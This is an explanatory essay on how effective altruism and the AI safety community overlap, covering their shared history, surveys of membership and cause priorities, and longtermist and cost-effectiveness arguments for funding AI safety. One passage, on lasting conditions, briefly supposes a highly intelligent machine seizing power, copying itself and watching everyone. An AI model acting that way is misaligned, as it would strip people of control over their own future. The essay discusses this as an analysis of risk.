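# The Overlap Between the AI-Futures Community and Effective Altruism, and How It Shapes Priorities

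## Effective altruism and the AI-futures community

Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and try to act on them. It took shape between about 2009 and 2012. The AI-futures community is a looser group of researchers, forecasters, writers, funders and policy staff whose main interest is how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. Many people belong to both. Donors with ties to effective altruism fund much of the research into how AI could go badly wrong, and the destruction of humanity by AI is now one of the movement's chief concerns. Opinions differ on whether effective altruists saw an important problem before other people did or talked themselves into an obsession. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran the largest grantmaker linked to the movement,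 has held both opinions, as he recounted in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016).

### Effective altruism and its causes

Effective altruism's best-known argument predates the movement. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer observed that most people would feel bound to wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child, even if it ruined a good suit, and asked why distance should excuse them from saving a child abroad at a similar price. Effective altruists added calculations of how much good a donation does. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes how Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, showed that health programmes in poor countries differ so widely in what they achieve per pound that a donor who fails to compare them could easily forgo 99 per cent of the possible benefit.

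William MacAskill, another of the Oxford founders, divided effective altruism into two projects in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019): working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and using the answers to improve the world. He provisionally defines "good" as wellbeing, counting everyone's equally. He does not specify how much anyone must give, and in a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent wanted the definition to include no demand for sacrifice. The definition also names no cause, which matters because effective altruists are free, and expected, to change causes if they find they could do more good elsewhere. A charity for the blind could not easily do the same.

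Effective altruists call the broad problems they choose between "cause areas" and the work of comparing them "cause prioritization". They usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The main cause areas are global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and catastrophes that could threaten humanity as a whole, especially pandemics and AI. MacAskill credits the community with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria in 2016, sparing 360 million hens from cages, and helping to make AI safety a mainstream part of machine learning research.

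Two further ideas connect effective altruists' work on hens and bednets to AI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so a catastrophe that left survivors could still qualify. The term comes from Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who worked at Oxford. (Karnofsky at first took it to mean extinction alone, he admits in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the longer version of his 2016 account.) Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* supplied much of the reasoning for it. He estimated that each second of delay in settling the nearby universe loses a hundred trillion possible lives, a figure that Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* quotes with some distaste. He still put safety ahead of speed,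 because extinction would lose all the possible lives, while delay loses only some. An effective altruist need not be a longtermist, though, because MacAskill's definition doesn't specify how much the distant future should weigh against a child with malaria today.

### The AI-futures community and the rationalists

The AI-futures community has no formal membership, and few of the people in it would use the name. Its core is AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Safety researchers work at the companies that build the most capable systems, at non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and in a few university groups. Around them are policy staff, forecasters who estimate when AI will match human abilities, and foundations that fund most of the work the companies do not pay for. AI ethics, the study of present harms such as discrimination,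 surveillance and the treatment of workers, has largely developed separately, with its own researchers and frequent disputes with AI safety.

Effective altruists account for a small part of the world's work on global health or animal welfare, but according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, they dominate AI safety, partly because they took up the problem so early. This is a journalist's judgment without a head count to support it, but few people in the field would find it surprising.

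The rationalists, the people around the website LessWrong who study how to reason well, connect the two communities. LessWrong opened in 2009 and grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that Bostrom's Oxford institute had helped to start in November 2006. Its central writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist who was also preoccupied with the danger of machines more intelligent than people. Newcomers to the site learned about probability theory, the biases of the human mind and, eventually, AI. The style appealed to people who wanted to do good by calculation. According to Open Philanthropy's document, Karnofsky was attracted to its explicit reasoning, use of Bayes's rule (the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence), extensive introspection and lower than usual level of politeness. Charity was a rare subject there at first, but in 2010 LessWrong published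 a case for giving generously and effectively, and later that year it held a contest for the best article on "efficient charity".

### How they met, 2000 to 2016

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to fear that a machine far more intelligent than its makers might harm them, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that danger. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford the same year. Sandberg, who worked there, says it spent several of its early years largely on the ethics of enhancing human abilities. AI was one of several topics at its 2008 conference on global catastrophes, where Yudkowsky spoke, and it began to make AI a primary subject only in 2011.

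The charitable side has separate origins. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two colleagues in finance, set up GiveWell in 2007 after finding that there was often no good data on what charities achieve. In November 2009 Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a substantial part of their income. Ord had calculated that if he earned a professor's salary and kept living like a student, he could pay to cure about 42,000 people of blindness. Sixty-four people joined in the first year and pledged $21 million between them, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd set up 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named after the number of hours in a working life. The two organisations needed a shared legal entity to hire staff, and in December 2011 seventeen people voted to call it the Centre for Effective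 Altruism, a name they did not intend for the public. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, was still leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". By February 2013 he noted that the community had settled on "Effective Altruism".

These two histories had already overlapped. In the year he founded GiveWell, Karnofsky met several people he later called "pre-effective-altruists", including Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman. They pointed him to Bostrom's argument and told him that AI was the risk to work on. He found them interesting but did not believe them. GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) records his view three years later that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame people laughed at them, but that the Singularity Institute was still not a good place to send money.

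Below that post, Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, a young philosopher, had an argument that effective altruists have repeated ever since. Karnofsky suspected a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone extracts a large sacrifice by describing a huge payoff with a tiny and unknowable probability. Beckstead answered that a voter in a swing state has roughly one chance in 10 million of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody considers voting there a case of Pascal's mugging. He argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would save 70 million expected lives, even counting only people already alive, so a one-in-10-million chance of achieving that could be worth paying for. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not trouble him if he trusted the estimate. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths on that condition, but in this case he had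 no estimate he could trust. Sixteen months later, Beckstead was one of the seventeen people who chose the name of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) set out his doubts about the institute on LessWrong. He thought future AI might well be a tool that gives answers and leaves people to act on them, and he took the institute's lack of support from qualified experts as a sign that the experts knew something its staff did not. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones his staff had not yet answered clearly in writing. According to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*, readers voted the critique above every earlier article on LessWrong, which suggests that the community was not a closed sect. In 2013, staff from GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and MIRI attended the first Effective Altruism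 Summit, a seven-day event in the San Francisco Bay Area whose speakers included Singer and Karnofsky.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) began in 2009 as one chapter of a book on existential risk and outgrew it. Karnofsky skimmed it before publication, thought it made MIRI's existing arguments more clearly, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it became a bestseller, and Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not persuade him, and none used his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 pushed him further. He had assumed that experts kept quiet because they had good rebuttals, but he now concluded that no established field had studied the question.

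By then he was in a position to act on it. GiveWell had partnered in 2011 with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and in 2014 the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project (Coefficient Giving since late 2025). On 6 May 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky promised it a larger share of senior staff time than any other cause. He also wrote that most of the few organisations working on the problem had connections to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream AI researchers.

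His explanation deserves some caution, partly because the absence of a good rebuttal is weaker evidence than a good argument. Karnofsky also acknowledged that his changes of mind had reinforced one another. As he came to respect effective altruists, he took their case about AI more seriously, and as the case looked better, he respected them more. By this time he was Beckstead's housemate, and he counted his changing social circle as a minor factor.

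### A charity captured, or a front from the start?

Quillette's version of these events is a fall from grace, in which a humanist movement for the world's poor wandered off into visions of apocalypse. The dates are awkward for it. Beckstead was defending work on existential risk before the movement had a name. Ord and MacAskill had both been active on Felicifia, a web forum for utilitarians, and so had Shulman. Even the words "effective altruism" had an earlier life among AI enthusiasts: a contributor to a wiki on futurist topics used them as a page title in 2003, and gave work on the singularity, the hoped-for leap to superhuman intelligence, as the best example. (The Oxford voters probably hit on the phrase independently.)

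Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, argues the opposite in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*. She argues that the founders cared about AI from the start and used poverty as bait. Her best evidence comes from old forum posts. In 2011 a pseudonymous writer, whom she identifies as a leader of Giving What We Can, recommended that the organization that became 80,000 Hours talk in public about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". MacAskill said in 2012 that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, existential risk dwarfs global poverty. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only insofar as it brought people to "the actual plot".

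Some leading figures ranked existential risk first, and some of them thought it prudent to leave it out of their publicity. It is fair to criticise their lack of candour, but this falls well short of showing that the poverty work was a disguise. Yudkowsky ran none of the poverty charities, and Karnofsky, who ran GiveWell, argued publicly in 2012 that donors should not fund Yudkowsky. Before 2014, GiveWell supported only global health and development. In the movement's first survey, taken that year, 71 per cent of respondents backed global poverty as a cause and 54 per cent backed at least one of the far future, AI risk or existential risk (they could choose several). The three most popular charities all fought disease or poverty, and MIRI came fourth, according to the EA Forum history.

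Effective altruism seems to have formed when several small groups, some concerned mostly with poverty and others mostly with extinction, found they liked the same way of arguing and merged before they had agreed on which problem mattered most.

### Identity, participation and pay

Saying that someone in AI "belongs to effective altruism" may mean that she calls herself an effective altruist, takes part in the movement's events or institutions, or is paid by its funders. Much of the disagreement over the size of the overlap comes from switching between these meanings.

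Identity depends on what people say about themselves, so surveys can measure it among those who respond. In a 2014 survey, 813 respondents described themselves as members of the effective altruism community. Some people identify with the community but have reservations, as Karnofsky did when he wrote in 2016 that he was part of it but did not support it unreservedly. He described most of his other housemates as sympathetic to its goals but not tightly integrated into it, a position that a yes-or-no question would not record.

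Conference lists, pledges and employment histories record participation in effective altruism. The Centre for Effective Altruism has sorted people by their level of involvement, from "audience" through "participants" to "core" and "leadership". Attending an event is weak evidence of conviction. For example, the investor Peter Thiel gave a keynote speech at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit, but that alone does not make him an effective altruist.

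Funding is the easiest of these to trace and the easiest to over-interpret. By Sandberg's figures, the Future of Humanity Institute drew 60 per cent of its funding between 2005 and 2016 from the Oxford Martin School, a university body, 20 per cent from the reinsurer Amlin, and the rest from private donors. Open Philanthropy then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Judging by grants alone, one would date the institute's tie to effective altruism to those years, but Ord had worked there and ideas had passed in both directions for much longer. Grants can also make a tie look closer than it is. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, yet Transformer's article criticised AI safety researchers for living in a bubble and depending on a tight circle of donors, including Coefficient Giving.

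## How many people belong to both

Nobody knows how many people are both effective altruists and AI safety workers. Surveys of effective altruists show fairly well what they think about AI, but not how many of them work on it. There are rough estimates of the size of the AI safety field, but almost no evidence on how many people in it are effective altruists.

### One overlap, two percentages

Even an exact count of the people in both groups would give two very different percentages, depending on which group is the denominator. If there were 10,000 engaged effective altruists and 1,100 AI safety workers, and 600 people were both, then 55 per cent of AI safety workers would be effective altruists, but only 6 per cent of effective altruists would work in AI safety. A visitor to an AI safety office might therefore conclude that AI safety is a branch of effective altruism, while a visitor to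 a local effective altruism group might conclude that the two have little to do with each other.

The figure of 600 is invented. If 300 people belonged to both, they would make up 27% of the field and 3% of the movement. If 900 did, they would make up 82% and 9%. Because the movement in this example is nine times the size of the field, effective altruists could go from a minority of the field to a majority without AI safety becoming a common job among effective altruists.

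AI safety is a small part of AI research. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025, nearly three times as many people as the whole AI safety field in the example. In the early 2020s Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39 per cent of them had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The figure would surely be higher today. Even so, effective altruists could make up most of the AI safety field and still be rare among the people who build AI.

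### How big each group is

The 10,000 and the 1,100 are close to real estimates, but those estimates are imprecise. In 2025 about 58,000 people showed at least a passing interest in the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes, such as by clicking a link in its newsletter. About 10,000 of them took part more than once, and about 4,900 attended a major conference or did something comparable. Roughly 2,700 recent participants held jobs that the Centre considered high-impact. Six hundred safety workers would equal 22 per cent of the 2,700 but 1 per cent of the 58,000, so any quoted share of "effective altruists" depends heavily on who is counted as one.

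Estimates of the size of the AI safety field have a similar problem. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, which Hilton wrote for 80,000 Hours in January 2023, put the number at about 400, up from an earlier figure of 300. By 2025 a spreadsheet of known organisations gave about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler estimated each organisation's number by intuition after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Readers noticed that one organisation was listed twice, and one reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people rather than the 30 listed. The spreadsheet also omits researchers who divide their time between safety and other work.

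Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours is "pretty confident" that the number of people working on misalignment is in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. If he is right, 1,100 is probably too low. The effective altruist share is then probably lower too, because a list of well-known safety organisations leaves out the people least likely to have come through the movement.

### What effective altruists think of AI

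The best evidence from the movement's side is the EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, has run since 2014. In *2024 version of the EA Survey*, Rethink Priorities said that the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, had provided half the money for the latest edition, and appealed for the rest. Anyone could take part through an open link, and *Please take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) encouraged responses from people who broadly identified with effective altruism or had any involvement in the community, "however loosely". In all, 2,078 people responded, about 40 per cent fewer than in 2022.

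About 1,850 respondents rated causes on a five-step scale from no resources at all to "top priority". AI risk, which had risen steadily in earlier surveys, tied with global health and poverty for first place, and about 70 per cent of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority. AI risk was a top priority for 35 per cent, global health for 30 per cent, animal welfare for 21 per cent and biosecurity for 15 per cent. Biosecurity had a slightly higher average rating than animal welfare because so many people placed it just below the top.

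These are opinions about where the movement's resources should go, and many people who think AI matters most have jobs in other fields. Only 28.7 per cent of respondents said their main way of doing good was working full time on an important cause, and those causes included malaria and chicken welfare as well as AI. The share of respondents working full time on AI safety is therefore probably far below the 35 per cent who ranked AI as the top cause.

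Priorities also vary with involvement. Rethink Priorities asked people to rate their own engagement with effective altruism on a five-point scale, and to say how they would divide the movement's resources. It treated the top two ratings as high engagement. Highly engaged respondents gave 38.9 per cent to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to causes that help people in the near term, while less engaged respondents gave 29.7 and 45.8 per cent respectively. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Siobhan Ballan calls engagement by far the strongest predictor of priorities, ahead of gender and other demographic traits.

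The "longtermist" category covered other global catastrophes as well as AI. Someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years might also object to calling it a long-term concern. Even so, respondents who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to the category as those who did not. A single survey cannot show whether involvement leads people to prioritize AI or whether those who are never persuaded gradually leave.

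Effective altruists may overestimate how much other effective altruists care about AI. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed about 250 of them, along with about 125 alignment researchers, and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that the community would rank AI and other existential risks higher. On a five-point scale, they gave AI risk an average of 3.84 and expected the community to give it 4.43. AE Studio designed this survey for effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work, so the average left out some of the strongest supporters of work on AI risk, while the predictions were about the whole community. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the average rating of AI in the EA Survey, which excluded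 no one, was also slightly below 4 out of 5.

### The missing count of AI safety workers

No one has published a good count from the AI side. It would require a fairly complete list of people in the field, a random sample from that list, and questions about whether respondents consider themselves effective altruists, take part in the movement, or first heard of AI risk through it. Existing surveys of the field mostly cover other topics, and their respondents differ greatly depending on where the researchers recruit.

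AE Studio found nearly all of its alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where effective altruists are much more common than in university computer science departments. Most of the researchers were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited mainly through the annual conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which attracts people who study AI ethics as well as AI safety. Of its 93 respondents, 71 per cent worked in academia, 68 per cent had a doctorate or were finishing one, and only about a third did mainly technical research. If both surveys had asked about effective altruism, AE Studio's would very likely have found a high share of effective altruists and the other a low one, and neither figure would represent AI safety as a whole.

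In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people, most of whom were doing longtermist work or considering it. According to Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the invitations went mostly to people whom the funder's staff or advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good. The respondents were much more engaged in effective altruism than those who took that year's EA Survey, which Open Philanthropy attributed to how it had selected them. The sample made sense for the survey's purpose, because Open Philanthropy wanted to find out what had helped these people into their careers. But it cannot show what share of AI safety workers came through effective altruism, because a safety researcher with no link to the movement was unlikely to be invited.

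Training programmes are a more promising source because they hold records on almost everyone who applies. MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 session and made about 120 offers. In late 2025 it surveyed its former fellows, and most of the 123 who replied worked in AI safety, though MATS (2026) warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. The results cover employers, publications and grants, but not effective altruism. Surveys from 2021 and 2022 covered career obstacles and opinions about AI risk, and also omitted membership of the movement. In one of them, by its organiser's estimate, about half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. One forecasting tournament asked its experts whether they had attended effective altruist meetups, but they were not a representative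 sample of the field either.

Effective altruists may well dominate AI safety, but any percentage put on their share is a guess. AE Studio's results suggest that the field's makeup differs from the movement's. About 80 per cent of the effective altruists it surveyed called themselves politically progressive, compared with 55 per cent of the alignment researchers. Among the effective altruists, men outnumbered women by about two to one.

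### People the counts miss

The EA Survey is voluntary, and its researchers suspect that less engaged people are less likely to take it. The survey may therefore overstate the movement's support for longtermist causes. Respondents as a whole gave 35.0 per cent of resources to longtermist causes and 36.6 per cent to near-term help for people. Those averages imply that a little under 60 per cent of respondents were highly engaged. If only 20 per cent of the whole movement were highly engaged, the shares would be roughly 31.5 per cent for longtermist causes and 42.6 per cent for near-term help for people. The 20 per cent figure is made up, but some correction in this direction seems right.

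The respondents also change a good deal between surveys. About 77 per cent of the 2022 respondents whom the researchers could have recognised by an email address or account did not reappear in 2024. Some had presumably left the movement, while others skipped the survey or used a different address.

On the AI side, the biggest uncertainty is how many of the newcomers are effective altruists. If the field grew from about 400 people at the start of 2023 to 1,100 in 2025, most of its 2025 members arrived during that time, even if nobody left. (Some of the growth only reflects better counting, because the later list included organisations that the earlier one had missed.) An impression of the field formed before 2023 is therefore a poor guide to it now. On the generous assumption that all 400 were effective altruists and stayed, the movement's share in 2025 would be 68 per cent if half of the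 700 newcomers were effective altruists and 36 per cent if none were. ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation by then, so a person could come to worry about it without meeting an effective altruist. One forecast put the number of people completing research fellowships in 2026 alone at 2,000 to 2,500.

Some people hold effective altruism's ideas but avoid its name. *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* describes former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety, and compares the trend to a tidal wave. Some have philosophical disagreements with effective altruism, though they are grateful to the donors who fund their research. Others think the label would not help an established researcher's reputation. MacAskill wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that some people now regard effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that is fading away.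 When a researcher drops the label but keeps the same friends, funder and opinions, a survey of identity will record a smaller overlap.

Some effective altruists would solve this problem by counting people by their values instead of their labels. They argue that nearly everyone who does the best work on AI safety is effectively one of them, even without using the name, because these people care about strangers, consider how many people a problem affects and take odd ideas seriously. Others in the movement reply that the answer depends on whose work one calls the best. They are not surprised to find a high proportion of effective altruists at institutes devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, since effective altruists steer one another there. They expect a far lower proportion among people who build the leading models or study cultural bias and job losses. The critics have the stronger argument.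 A count by values would include people who came to care about humanity without any help from effective altruism, so it would greatly exaggerate how many people the movement had brought into the field.

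## How effective altruist reasoning leads to AI

Someone could care about strangers, take odd ideas seriously, and still spend a lifetime working on malaria. To get from "do the most good" to AI safety, an effective altruist also needs views about risk, how many people will live in the future, and where extra money makes the most difference. Effective altruists disagree about all of these.

### From strangers abroad to people not yet born

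Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child rules out distance as a reason to care less. Longtermists treat time the same way. If a child's death matters equally in Oxford and Malawi, they see no reason it should matter less in 300 years. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) admit that their argument depends heavily on this, and that even a modest discount on future wellbeing would defeat it. They report that nearly all moral philosophers reject such a discount, but that only 38 per cent of economists who specialise in the question did so in a survey.

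The reasoning also relies on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people counts as saving 100 lives. By this standard, an option that will probably fail can be better than a safe one if it could do enough good, and protecting humanity's future could do a great deal. Bostrom (2003) imagined 10 billion people living around each of the 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies. He calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years in settling them.

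The same paper reaches a more modest conclusion for readers who do not count people who would never exist as a loss. In that case, each person alive would lose about 40 years of life to extinction, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. Preventing it would be "a very important but not completely dominating concern", unless some people now living might live to enjoy the settled galaxies.

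Greaves and MacAskill's argument does not depend on humanity settling other galaxies. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, about 10,000 centuries, with 10 billion lives in each, 100 trillion people are still to come. They regard this as far too low, because even a small chance of space settlement or conscious computer programs raises the expected number enormously, and they put the minimum at a trillion trillion.

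A vast future supports the argument only if people can affect it now. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, so Greaves and MacAskill look for conditions that would last. Extinction is an obvious example, and they argue that rule by a highly intelligent machine could be another. Such a machine would not age, could copy itself and could watch everyone. It might seize power to pursue its own aims, or a dictator might build it to preserve his own aims.

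In either case an enormous population, perhaps mostly of AI systems, could live under it, well or badly. This gives AI an advantage over asteroids as a cause, because a person who sees no loss in happy people never being born may be unmoved by extinction but can still care how well a future population lives. Greaves and MacAskill apply the argument to careers as well as donations, and conclude that a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety would do more good in expectation by choosing AI safety.

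### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Karnofsky devised the framework that effective altruists use to compare problems around 2013, when he still doubted the case for AI. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted it. The formula is a product of three ratios:

- importance = good done / percentage of the problem solved
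- tractability = percentage of the problem solved / percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources / extra dollar

When one multiplies them, the middle terms cancel and leave good done per extra dollar.

Suppose AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing everyone. With 8 billion people alive today, removing a hundredth of that risk would save 80,000 lives in expectation. Suppose also that the field spends $100 million a year, and that a 1 per cent increase in spending would remove 0.001 per cent of the risk. An extra $1 million would then save 80 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. If the field already spent $10 billion a year, the same $1 million would increase spending by only 0.01 per cent, and the cost per life saved would rise to $1.25 million.

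The hundredfold difference comes entirely from assuming that a 1 per cent increase achieves as much in a large field as in a small one. Returns usually diminish as a field grows, but a small field may also lack the experienced people who could put new money to use. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours and the wider movement prize neglectedness with very little justification. Neglectedness may also be counted twice, because in conversation "tractable" often means that a dollar goes a long way, which already includes any advantage from the field being small. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* observes that very few people try to solve the equation; most use it as a list of things to think about.

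### What a billion dollars might buy

In a larger version of the example, spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. That would save 80,000 living people in expectation, although the money would almost certainly save nobody and would have a very small chance of saving everybody.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the average cost of saving a life at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for malaria nets. At $12,500 a life, AI safety is less cost-effective than either. But if the same $1 billion cut the risk by 1 in 10,000, the cost would fall to $1,250 a life, well below both. AI safety breaks even with malaria nets at a risk reduction of 1 in 44,000, and with vitamin A supplements at 1 in 28,000. It is hard to imagine what evidence could show whether a research grant is more cost-effective than these charities.

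GiveWell's cost-effectiveness figures are uncertain too. It calls them "extremely rough" and advises against taking them literally. The next grant may also be less cost-effective than the average past one. In 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year to $1 billion, nearly doubling its total commitments to them. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) credits the earlier money with saving more than 100,000 lives. That comes to roughly $10,000 a life, presumably because some of the grants paid for other benefits. A billion dollars for global health therefore looks closer to the hypothetical billion for AI than single charities' costs per life saved suggest.

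A fair comparison would also count the years of life saved, because malaria mostly kills children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Using Bostrom's figure of 40 years lost per person, $12,500 per life is about $310 per year of life. Coefficient Giving now expects its health grants to save a year of healthy life for every $100.

Counting future generations changes the result. If 100 trillion people are still to come, spending $1 billion to cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 is worth a billion lives, at $1 each. AI safety would match malaria nets even if the same money cut the risk by only 1 in 550 million. The calculation still needs a probability, but almost any guess will be high enough for AI safety to match or beat the nets.

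The figure of 1 in 100,000 is a guess. Greaves and MacAskill note that in surveys, experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI at 1 to 10 per cent. To be cautious, they assume 0.1 per cent over the coming century. They then estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent at least one in a hundred of those catastrophes, but acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for this. The surveys don't measure how much a billion dollars would reduce the danger.

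If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, the figures in Greaves and MacAskill's paper imply that $100 saves 0.025 lives through malaria nets, 0.00003 through further asteroid detection, 0.02 through pandemic preparation and 100 through AI safety. Of the three long-term causes, only AI safety saves more lives per dollar than nets on this estimate. It also has the least evidence behind it, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and price the telescopes.

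Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. Their sample probably misses some of the best work, because much of the debate takes place in blogs, books and reports that aren't peer-reviewed. But even in better research, there would be no past human extinctions from which to calculate a rate, and people who adopt one another's probability estimates will also adopt any errors in them.

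### Which ideas go with a high rating for AI

The 2024 EA Survey offers some evidence that effective altruists who favour AI are more likely than others to accept the philosophy behind the argument. Respondents who rated AI highly as a cause were more likely to agree that effects on the very long-term future matter most, that one should be roughly neutral about risk even if this means a greater chance of achieving nothing, and that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings. They were also more comfortable with projects with a low probability of success but a high impact, and less willing to have the community defer to mainstream experts.

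These associations were moderate, and the same ideas were also associated with lower ratings for global health and climate change. Concern about pandemics and nuclear war had no strong link to any of these ideas. People can worry about pandemics for ordinary reasons, such as having lived through one. In 2024, concern about AI still seemed to depend more on philosophy, or at least to be more common among people drawn to these philosophical ideas.

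Most of the ideas were far from universally accepted. The 2022 survey, which introduced the questions, reports the percentages. Average agreement hardly changed over the next two years.

| Idea | Agreed, 2022 | Disagreed, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with low-probability, high-impact projects | 66% | 19% |
| The very long-term future matters most | 46% | 37% |
| Roughly neutral about risk | 37% | 41% |
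| Most future value lies in digital or other non-biological minds | 27% | 43% |
| Defer to mainstream experts on most topics | 23% | 46% |

Opinion on the long-term future split into two camps, with relatively few people in the middle. The first four ideas tended to go together, and in 2022 they accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in how far people preferred longtermist causes to ones that help people sooner, which leaves plenty of room for other influences. A survey also cannot show whether the ideas or the concern about AI came first. Some respondents may have reasoned from the ideas to AI, while others may have become worried about AI and then picked up the ideas from people they met.

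### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky is a useful case because he published his objections before he gave them up. At first he assumed that experts had good rebuttals, so he counted their silence against the cause. After deciding that no established field had studied the question, he took that silence as a sign of neglect and therefore a reason to support the cause. He still lacked an estimate, as he had in 2010, of anyone's chance of reducing the risk, but he no longer had reasons to think that chance negligible. With stakes this large, that was enough to justify a serious effort. New friendships also played a part, but anyone can check his published arguments to see which ones he abandoned.

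Open Philanthropy later tried to support its beliefs about AI more rigorously. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined its research team on the subject in 2019, recalls an early summary of what they were investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, says the team wanted a thoughtful outsider to be able to follow the reasoning without having to trust the staff, and either accept it or point out the mistake. One model for this was GiveWell's public reports on malaria nets.

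The ambition was admirable, but Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority in 2016, some years before the research. The reports that Carlsmith lists also mainly cover when powerful AI will arrive, how quickly it will change the world and how it could go wrong. They don't estimate how much good the next dollar does, as GiveWell's reports on bed nets do.

### Tiny chances of huge payoffs

Philosophers now treat Karnofsky's old worry about Pascal's mugging as a technical problem called fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one. Most people would save the thousand, and they may well doubt a theory that implies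 they shouldn't.

Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Part of their defence is that the alternatives are worse, and they cite work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas on a long series of gambles. The series starts with a certain, modest benefit, and each step offers a far larger prize with a slightly lower chance of success. Each trade looks sensible, but the series ends with a near-hopeless bet on an astronomical prize. To avoid that bet, a person must at some point refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because of an arbitrarily small drop in the odds. That seems unreasonable too, though not obviously more so than letting the thousand die.

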